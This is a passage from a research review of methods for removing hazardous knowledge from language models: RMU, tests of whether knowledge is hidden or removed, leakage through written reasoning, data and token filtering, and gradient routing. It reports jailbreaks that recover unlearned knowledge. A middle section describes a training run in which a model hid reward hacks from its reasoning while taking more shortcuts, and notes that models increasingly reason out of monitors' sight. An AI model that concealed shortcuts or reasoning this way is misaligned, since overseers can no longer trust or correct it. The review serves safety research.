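More recent tests have mostly confirmed that RMU can reduce scores on hazardous questions to the level of guessing, but not on every model. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the targeted biology questions from 69.1% to 25.0%. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, it had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, whose perplexity on every collection of text stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 times its original value. The settings may not have suited the model, since Li and colleagues had to set c to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the two larger models.

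Newer methods have not clearly outperformed RMU. Xu and colleagues describe ReGLU, which restricts the changes to directions that the retain set uses little. It lowered Zephyr's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1% while keeping at least 95% of its MMLU score. An earlier method of the same type lowered the average to 38.1%. RMU's original results average 29.7% on the same two tests and keep 98% of the MMLU score. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports that the best of its new combinations scored 0.674 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, against 0.677 for RMU. Both comparisons use RMU's published 2024 figures, not a new run under the same conditions.

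RMU does worse on other criteria. Xu and colleagues report a comparison on TOFU that also counted privacy, meaning how hard it is to tell from the model that certain data were in its training set. A simplified version of NPO outranked RMU, although RMU suppressed the forget set more, because RMU also reduced the model's general ability more. When the researchers left privacy out, the ranking changed in favour of gradient ascent with a retain term.

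Unlearning still damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* describes the damage as severe for harmless questions close to the forget set. *RA²* (2026) compared RMU, a variant of RMU and a new method on Zephyr, and found that all three scored similarly on broad tests of ability but differed mainly on questions close to the forget set. On Qwen3-8B, RMU and its variant also lost more on MMLU than the new method did. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a virologist could still use the model.

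Narrower edits may help. PISCES, another method in Xu and colleagues' survey, uses a separate network to break a layer's activity into many simpler features, picks out those that correspond to a concept, and edits the matching directions in the weights. On two families of models, it preserved unrelated knowledge better than competing methods and was modestly better at removing the target concept. It works only if researchers can find features that isolate the target, which seems more plausible for a single concept than for a field like virology.

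### Hidden or removed

A score of 25% is expected both from a model that has lost a subject and from one that still has the subject in its weights but can no longer access it. Researchers call the knowledge "removed" in the first case and "hidden" in the second, and much of the dispute over unlearning is about which of the two the methods achieve.

The way RMU works gives some reason to suspect that it hides knowledge rather than removes it. RMU changes only three of Zephyr's 32 layers, so any fact stored in the weights of the other 29 must still be there, and only the activity reaching those layers has changed. But Li and colleagues found evidence against this. Linear probes trained on every layer of the unlearned models did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack on Yi-34B with one question from each subject. The attack got past the original model's refusals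 in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

Probes and attacks can both miss knowledge that remains in a model. A probe reads the model's activity, so it can miss a fact that is stored in the weights but doesn't appear in that activity. When one attack fails, another might still succeed. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that people have extracted hazardous information from RMU models with hand-written jailbreaks, although the models resisted many automated attacks. In a reasoning model, the knowledge can also appear in the written reasoning.

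Attacks are still useful for comparing methods. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Llama-3-8B scored 25.0% on ordinary questions after unlearning with RMU and 26.1% after unlearning with a simplified version of NPO. Under adversarial prompts, the scores rose to at most 28.1% with RMU and 60.1% with the NPO variant. Users could still recover much of the knowledge that the NPO variant seemed to have removed. But a strong enough attack can make a model produce text it never learned, so Xu and colleagues want researchers to check positive results by running the same attack on strings that were never in the training data.

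Further training is a more thorough test of whether knowledge is gone, but the result can be ambiguous. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. The training may have uncovered knowledge that was still there or taught the model the subject again. The speed of recovery can't settle which happened without a comparison, such as a model whose training data left the subject out.

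Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the condition is

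I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the answer from the weights.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They collect independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, so that learning some doesn't help a model guess the others. They make the model unlearn all of them, then retrain it on four fifths and test it on the remaining fifth. A model that has lost the test facts should still be guessing. If it answers correctly, the facts must have still been in its weights, and the retraining only made them accessible again.

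They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped. They compared gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on incorrect answers, in each case choosing settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. They then computed

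recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate is a ratio of raw accuracies, not corrected for guessing, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of the original advantage over guessing. Even so, the methods had hidden most of this knowledge rather than removed it.

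To test whether the retain term was holding the methods back, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the dates. The facts also often came back when there was no retain term. These methods seem able to ruin a model before they remove the targeted knowledge.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these facts was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on incorrect answers, but it remained high after RMU. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so the model recovered little after the first two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts, but if they are right, benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning look more thorough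 than it is for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked that the test could find knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the birthdays intact in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35%, but retraining the model on some of them raised its accuracy on the others to 83%.

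A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not restore the others, and the test would wrongly indicate that they had been removed. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it suits dates better than skills. A model that practises writing code on one set of problems gets better at other problems too. Deeb and Roger say their test therefore can't show whether a method has removed an ability like programming, and much of what worries developers about hacking is an ability of that kind.

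Full removal is also more than some developers need. Deeb and Roger accept that hidden knowledge could in principle be safe enough if no prompt brings it out, but they say jailbreak resistance is hard to measure directly and researchers have tended to overestimate it.

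## Removing a subject from a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models can reveal hidden knowledge in what they write before they answer, where they recall facts, rule out options and correct themselves, sometimes for thousands of words. Most unlearning methods predate reasoning models, and most tests score only the final answer. A model can therefore pass by refusing or answering incorrectly, even if its reasoning contains the material the developer meant to remove. A company that hosts its model can hide the reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it.

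### Clean answers, leaking reasoning

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, measured the problem on two open-weight reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both are distilled models, which means that their developer trained them on the output of a larger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The researchers applied RMU, which pushes the model's activity on hazardous text toward a meaningless point. They then had another model, o3-mini, sort the reasoning on each WMDP question into one of four categories:

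- C1: the reasoning is irrelevant to the question.
- C2: it adds facts or inferences that bear on the question or its answer.
- C3: it correctly rules out at least one wrong option.
- C4: it points to, supports or analyses the right option, openly or by implication.

They counted only C1 as a success. After RMU, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 30.7% of the questions correctly, not far above guessing, but 19.7% of its reasoning still leaked, meaning it fell into C2, C3 or C4. The 14-billion-parameter model's leak rate was 31.2%. Before unlearning, the leak rates were 72.5% and 86.5%, so RMU removed most of the leaks, but it was less thorough with the reasoning than with the answers. The smaller model kept about 16% of its advantage over guessing and 27% of its leaks, while the larger model kept 11% of its advantage and 36% of its leaks.

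Some of these leaks may be harmless or accidental. C2 covers any relevant fact, even a harmless one, and a model that picks an option at random and then argues for it will support the right one about a quarter of the time.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, built a finer measure. They took TOFU's questions about invented authors, added written reasoning to each answer, and fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on the result. After unlearning, they matched each step of the reference reasoning with the most similar step in the model's new reasoning, then averaged the similarities. Comparing whole texts can mislead, because the same steps in a different order look new, and an identical opening sentence can make different reasoning look the same.

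The comparison gives one score for shared words, w, and one for shared meaning, m. GPT-4o adds a rating, g, of how far the reasoning retains or hints at the forgotten answer. All three run from 0 to 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of what each leaves over:

reasoning forget score = 3 / (1/(1 − w) + 1/(1 − m) + 1/(1 − g))

A score of 1 would mean that nothing survived. The harmonic mean stays close to the worst of the three results. If w and m are both 0.5 and g is 0.9, the score is 3/14, or about 0.21, while an ordinary average would give 0.37.

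Yoon and colleagues then trained the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of the authors, without training it to change its reasoning. It scored 0.92 for forgetting in its answers and 0.08 in its reasoning. With 5% of the authors, the scores were 0.77 and 0.004. The model still wrote out the facts in its reasoning, then answered that it did not know them.

Gradient ascent on the answers alone had a similar effect. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, this method scored 0.36 for answers and 0.02 for reasoning. Applying it to the reasoning alone raised the reasoning score to 0.35 and left the answer score almost unchanged at 0.34, perhaps because the model had relied on the reasoning to reach its answers. Yoon and colleagues also trained the model to write puzzled reasoning that ends in "I don't know". This scored 0.68 for answers and 0.53 for reasoning when the model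 had to forget 1% of the authors, but only 0.39 and 0.18 when it had to forget 10%.

### Applying RMU to the reasoning

Wang and colleagues first tried two simple fixes: starting the model's response with an empty reasoning section, and penalising words such as "wait" and "but", which reasoning models often use to reconsider a point. Neither helped much. The smaller model's leak rate fell from 19.7% to 18.9% with the empty section and to 19.6% with the penalty.

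They then extended RMU itself. Their method, R²MU, has four steps:

1. Split each text in the forget set into segments of equal length.
2. Have the model write reasoning in response to each segment.
3. Train the model so that its activity on this reasoning moves to the same meaningless point as its activity on the forget text.
4. During the same training, hold its activity on a collection of worked mathematical reasoning close to the original model's.

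In symbols, the training minimises

loss = RMU loss + a × average of ‖h(r) − c·u‖² + b × average of ‖h(s) − h₀(s)‖²

where r is the reasoning about the forget text, s is the mathematical reasoning, and a and b are weights. The other symbols mean the same as in RMU. The table gives the results in per cent. The reasoning tests are two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

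| Measure | 8B original | 8B, RMU | 8B, R²MU | 14B original | 14B, RMU | 14B, R²MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that leaks (C2 to C4) | 72.5 | 19.7 | 1.0 | 86.5 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| Correct answers on WMDP | 61.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| Average of three reasoning tests | 52.7 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 65.7 | 48.9 | 63.0 |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 68.4 |

Without the mathematical reasoning term, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks or further training could restore the removed material.

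R²MU's low leak rates can come from a model writing nonsense, which also counts as irrelevant reasoning. Maccoby and Wang (2026) found in *REDaCT* that this is largely what happens on R-TOFU. When they applied R²MU to the 8-billion-parameter model, none of its answers revealed a forgotten fact, but its reasoning collapsed on at least 95% of the questions about forgotten authors. In the example they print, the model writes a few unrelated words, then gets stuck in a loop and never finishes its reasoning or gives an answer.

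Wang and colleagues' tests were poorly suited to detecting this. Their judge would classify gibberish as C1, a broken model can still score at chance on multiple-choice questions, and two of their three reasoning tests were in mathematics, which the training had protected.

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirmed the collapse in *GUARD*, scoring responses from 0 to 1 on whether they were well formed, fluent and free of invented facts. On R-TOFU, the original models scored about 0.98. After R²MU, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.02 or 0.03, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored between 0.17 and 0.30. Both scored about 0.34 on a set of harmful requests, so the collapse isn't always so complete. It could also be milder on WMDP, whose material the models learned in pretraining.

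The damage also spreads beyond the forgotten material. In Maccoby and Wang's tests, R²MU lowered the model's score on questions about other invented authors, real authors and general facts from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. Yan and colleagues found that R²MU lowered the smaller model's average on three reasoning tests from 0.48 to 0.39, a much larger loss than Wang and colleagues reported.

### Giving the model something else to write

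R²MU trains the model away from certain reasoning without specifying what should replace it. Three papers from 2026 supply a replacement.

Maccoby and Wang's system, REDaCT, corrects the reasoning after the model writes it, without changing the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence for facts from the forget set, reading it together with the user's question and up to two earlier sentences. The system deletes the first sentence that leaks such a fact and everything after it, inserts a "corrective embedding", and has the model continue from there. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as input to the model, and this one doesn't correspond to any real word. The system can repeat the correction up to three times, and it also checks the final answer.

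The researchers learn the corrective embedding in advance by minimising

loss = L_refuse + max(0, m₁ − L_leak) + max(0, L_other − m₂)

Each L is the model's prediction loss on one possible continuation after the embedding: a refusal, the original leaking text, or unrelated reasoning about a retained author. The first term makes the refusal likely. The second makes the leak unlikely but has no effect once L_leak reaches m₁. The third keeps ordinary reasoning possible without making it more likely than the refusal. With m₂ at 1, every response was a coherent refusal. At 0, the model invented more facts, and at 3 or above, its reasoning collapsed more often.

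On the 8-billion-parameter model, no final answer leaked forgotten information, and a language model rated the reasoning at least 0.977 out of 1 for forgetting. The score for retained knowledge stayed within 0.016 of the original. Responses took 5.9% longer on questions about forgotten authors and 0.8% longer on others. Maccoby and Wang also wrote indirect questions, each drawing on about three of the originals. The final answers to these also leaked nothing, and the reasoning scored at least 0.92, although 7% of the responses in the smallest set collapsed.

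These results come from two small models and a fixed list of facts about invented people. It is fairly easy to tell whether a sentence reveals a named author's birthplace. No such list exists for virology, and many sentences about it could come from an ordinary biology textbook. A classifier that judges sentences one at a time may also miss a leak spread over several.

A more basic limit is that REDaCT leaves the facts in the model's weights. The classifier found a leak in the model's first attempt at all 400 questions in the largest forget set, so the model was still recalling the facts each time. Maccoby and Wang therefore describe REDaCT as a mitigation at the time of use. It is more like the classifiers that companies place around hosted models than like unlearning, and someone who has the weights can run the model without it.

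Yan and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains the replacement into the weights. They collect responses in which the model leaks and have another model rewrite each one so that the reasoning becomes uncertain and ends in a refusal. They then find a short sequence of artificial tokens that makes the unchanged model respond this way, and train the model to do so without them. GUARD's responses scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for quality on R-TOFU, far better than R²MU's. But on the smaller model, GUARD scored only 0.60 to 0.63 for forgetting in the reasoning, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 for R²MU.

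Part of that gap may arise because Yoon and colleagues' score counts shared wording, and a fluent attempt at a question will share more words with the reference reasoning than gibberish does. Rephrased questions, jailbreaks and three-turn conversations lowered GUARD's score for the reasoning only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.58 or 0.59.

In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) object to refusals because an observer can infer what a developer removed from the questions the model always declines. They have the model invent a different answer and plausible reasoning that leads to it, then train it in rounds to prefer that invented response to its current one. This may suit private information, where the removal itself is worth hiding. It seems a poor choice for a subject like virology, since a student with an innocent question would get a confident but false answer.

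### Whether the knowledge goes with the text

A model's written reasoning need not record everything its layers compute, so removing a subject from the text may leave it available to the model. Yoon and colleagues found a fairly direct sign of this. They trained a model to refuse questions about an author outright, without reasoning about the author first. After four passes through the training data, it seemed to have forgotten everything, but when they made it answer with little or no reasoning, it still gave many of the answers it had seemed to forget. The training had apparently tied the refusal to the model's usual way of starting a response and left the facts in place.

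Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports a related effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The report examines whether the model mentioned the shortcuts it took. These shortcuts, or reward hacks, are ways to score well on a task without doing what the task's designers intended, such as tampering with the tests that check a program.

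Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less.

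If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The training would then have changed the model's wording much more than its behaviour.

This run concerned shortcuts, not a domain of knowledge. A shortcut could presumably still earn the model a good score if it went unmentioned, so training favoured keeping the behaviour and dropping the words. Unlearning usually penalises the right answer too, so it doesn't favour keeping the behaviour. R²MU also changes the model's internal activity as well as its wording.

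Here too, a model may be able to satisfy training pressure on its written reasoning by changing only the text. The risk would be greater if a developer later rewarded an unlearned model for solving problems in a neighbouring subject, because any hidden knowledge that helped would be useful again, whether or not the model wrote it down. To check for this, a developer could probe the model's activity or, as Yoon and colleagues did, compare its answers with and without written reasoning.

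Newer models depend less on written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without visible reasoning that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

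*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve this silent reasoning. All the unlearning experiments above used distilled models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. In a frontier model, written reasoning that never mentions virology would be weaker evidence that the model isn't using it.

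## Leaving a subject out of the training data

The methods described so far all start with a model that has already learned the subject, so the knowledge may still be in its weights even if its behaviour doesn't show it. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing text on the subject before pretraining. The model can then learn the subject only from text the filter missed and from what it can infer from related subjects. But the developer has to choose the subject before the most expensive stage of training, and correcting a bad filter means training the model again.

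### How a filtering pipeline works

A pretraining set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to cost very little per document. O'Brien and colleagues searched more than 400 million documents for text related to biological weapons. Their pipeline had four steps:

1. They screened for keywords. A language model read the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and listed terms typical of them, about 6,000 in all. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training set without further checks. About 92% of documents passed this way.
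2. They ran a classifier on the rest. This was a small language model that they had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted material.
3. They removed every document that scored above a threshold. They usually set it at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a document had to look almost certainly harmless to stay.
4. They made up for the lost text. In the last part of training, they put in documents that contained the keywords but that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They also repeated a little of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

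Without the last step, a filtered model would train on less text, and its scores might fall for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues solved the same problem by drawing their filtered set from a larger pool. The classifier uses more compute than the other filtering steps, but even the most thorough version of O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline added only 0.83% to the compute used for training.

Filters make two kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that really are unwanted. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put O'Brien and colleagues' classifier at 98% recall and 44% precision. Suppose a training set has a million documents and 10,000 of them concern the subject. A filter with those figures would catch 9,800 and miss 200, and it would also throw out about 12,500 harmless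 documents. Researchers often combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter would score 1, and this one would score 0.61.

A high F1 score doesn't guarantee a useful filter. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest counted names from a list. Another compared how well two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, predicted a document. The best method used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge each document against written rules, and had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

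The large classifier took too much compute to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small one. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on everything. They suspect the classifier test was misleading because a language model had written the test documents, which differ from real training text. In the end they used the small classifier alone.

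Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifiers find text about a subject, whereas developers want to remove text that makes a model better at it. The two mostly overlap, but a passage could teach a useful skill without mentioning the subject.

### Removing weapons-related documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most detailed public test of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialised material.

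The strong filter removed every document that failed the keyword screen, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the last part. The weak filter did the same in the first part but used the classifier in the last part, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

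| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| WMDP biology, robust questions with options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the answer options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing, and the weakly filtered model kept about 16% of its advantage over guessing. With the options shown, the models kept 58% and 50% of their advantage, even on questions that other models couldn't all guess from the options alone. Some of that remaining advantage is probably test-taking skill. How well filtering appears to work therefore depends on whether the test shows the options.

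The weak filter didn't measurably lower scores on the general tests. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a small part of which covers biology, by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It's hard to see why removing virology would help with that, so small differences between these models may not mean much. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of a model's training documents had so little effect. They came to think that filters more often remove too little than too much.

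They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that turns a model's activity on harmful text away from its original direction. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included 16 solved examples, while filtering held up better on average against automatically generated attack text. Models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one alone. Filtering's clearest advantage is that a filtered model gains hazardous knowledge much more slowly under further training. But neither filter stops a model from using hazardous information in the prompt.

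These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to chat.

The researchers also tried to teach the models falsehoods, rather than only keeping them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the papers in the forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text drastically and kept returning to school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the last part of training.

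Training filtered models on false papers brought no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised their scores on hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the field's language to guess better among the options. They also think the models didn't form a coherent false belief because the thousands of papers were rewritten separately, each with its own errors. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs in a smaller demonstration, so the idea may work with more carefully designed text.

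Anthropic's own filtering experiment, by Chen and colleagues, had a smaller effect. WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. This 2.9-point fall is probably real, since the uncertainty in each figure is only 0.4 points. But the unfiltered model was already close to guessing and had little knowledge to remove, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model that knows the subject well.

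Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Their results in mathematics were too noisy to show a clear pattern. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell first in chemistry and biology, as expected for the subjects closest to the target.

### Filtering single words

If only a sentence or two of a document concerns the subject, removing the whole document wastes the rest, but keeping it can let the model learn the subject. Researchers noticed such learning in GPT-2, an early language model. It was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from short French quotations in some of them.

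Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They either left medical words visible without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker, which they call removal.

Both ways require a label for every token, and nobody has a large collection of text labelled that way. Rathi and Radford created such a collection with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They had a language model describe each feature and kept about 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

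Running this labeling method on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier draws on two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It needs context from both sides of a word because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on ordinary web text.

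Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured a compute slowdown. Let L_u(C) be the prediction loss on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with computing power C, and L_f(C) the loss of a filtered one. The slowdown is

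slowdown = C / C′, where L_u(C′) = L_f(C)

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times, presumably in part because medical passages remained in documents that were mostly about something else.

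The gap widened as the models grew. To see how this can happen, suppose that both losses fall as powers of the computing power, with L_u = A·C^(−β) and L_f = B·C^(−γ). Then

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/β) × C^(1 − γ/β)

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly than unfiltered ones on medical text as computing power grows, so γ is smaller than β and the slowdown keeps rising. If γ were half of β, a hundredfold increase in computing power would make the slowdown ten times larger.

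*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and suggests a reason. A small model gets better at specialised text mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. As models grow, more of the improvement has to come from learning the subject itself, and a model trained on filtered data has little text to learn it from.

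The figure of 7,000 can mislead, because prediction loss changes slowly with computing power. If β were 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 19% higher. Both increases are substantial, but the first is only about three times the second, while the slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200.

Other tests showed a similar but smaller effect. On two medical exams, the filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance. On consumer health questions, a language model rated the token-filtered models' answers about 10 times worse than the unfiltered model's for correctness, and 3 to 4 times worse for relevance and coherence. Document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly, and scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change.

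When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. One remedy is to filter more aggressively. A poor classifier will then discard a lot of harmless text but an even larger share of the unwanted text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. With aggressive filtering, the trade-off between medicine and other subjects improved as the models grew, although all the aggressively filtered models did somewhat worse overall.

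Rough labels also harm token classifiers less than document classifiers. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered nearly as well as one trained on labels for tokens. A large token classifier trained on the output of a weak one outperformed it, but a large document classifier did worse than the classifier whose output it was trained on.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that filtering misses. Even the 5-billion-parameter models of Roland and colleagues are too small to rule this out.

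### Confining a subject to a removable part of the model

Another approach is to train the model on everything but store what it learns about the unwanted subject in weights that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this during pretraining.

In ordinary training, every example can change weights throughout the network. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, m, that depends on the example's label. In the simplest version, the change to a weight θ after example x is

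change in θ = −η × m(x) × ∂L/∂θ

where L is the prediction loss and η sets the size of the training steps. If m is 1, the weight changes as usual, and if m is 0, it stays the same. On text about virology, a developer can set m to 1 for a small reserved group of weights and to 0 for the rest. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This method needs labels, and a developer could use the same labels to filter the data instead. Cloud and colleagues argue for the method because of an effect they call absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the reserved weights, the model also uses those features on similar text that nobody labelled. This reduces its errors on that text, so training is less likely to build the same features in other weights.

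In one demonstration, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single unit in several layers. The unit also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

One experiment used a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests or trees. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. When some were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both immediately and after brief retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

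In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine". At first, deleting the reserved units did more damage on ordinary web text, where the prediction loss rose by 1.94, than on hazardous biology papers, where it rose by 1.69. They then repaired the model by training it on some ordinary text, and retrained it briefly on two of the hazardous papers. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on hazardous papers and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The result was almost the same when they left the 20 routed items out of the loss calculation, which suggests that the model had lost more than those words.

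Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of the units' activity, which also disturbs what other weights learn. Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the weights themselves and treat training text in three ways:

- If the label puts a text in the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights change.
- If the label marks a text as safe, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
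- If the label is uncertain or missing, training proceeds as normal.

To measure how much unlabelled text gets past this arrangement, they trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In one run with gradient masking, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. In a 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

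Shilov and colleagues also found some direct evidence of absorption. They gave a trained model Spanish text without masks and found that most of the relative change would have gone to the reserved weights. But the other weights would still have changed noticeably, so the size of the changes can't fully explain the low leakage.

Spanish is easy to tell from English, so the researchers also tested a harder case. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Many articles it labels as medicine or chemistry also contain biology, so the labels were imperfect in a realistic way. The researchers compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

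The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects. A negative figure means the ordinary model would need more.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

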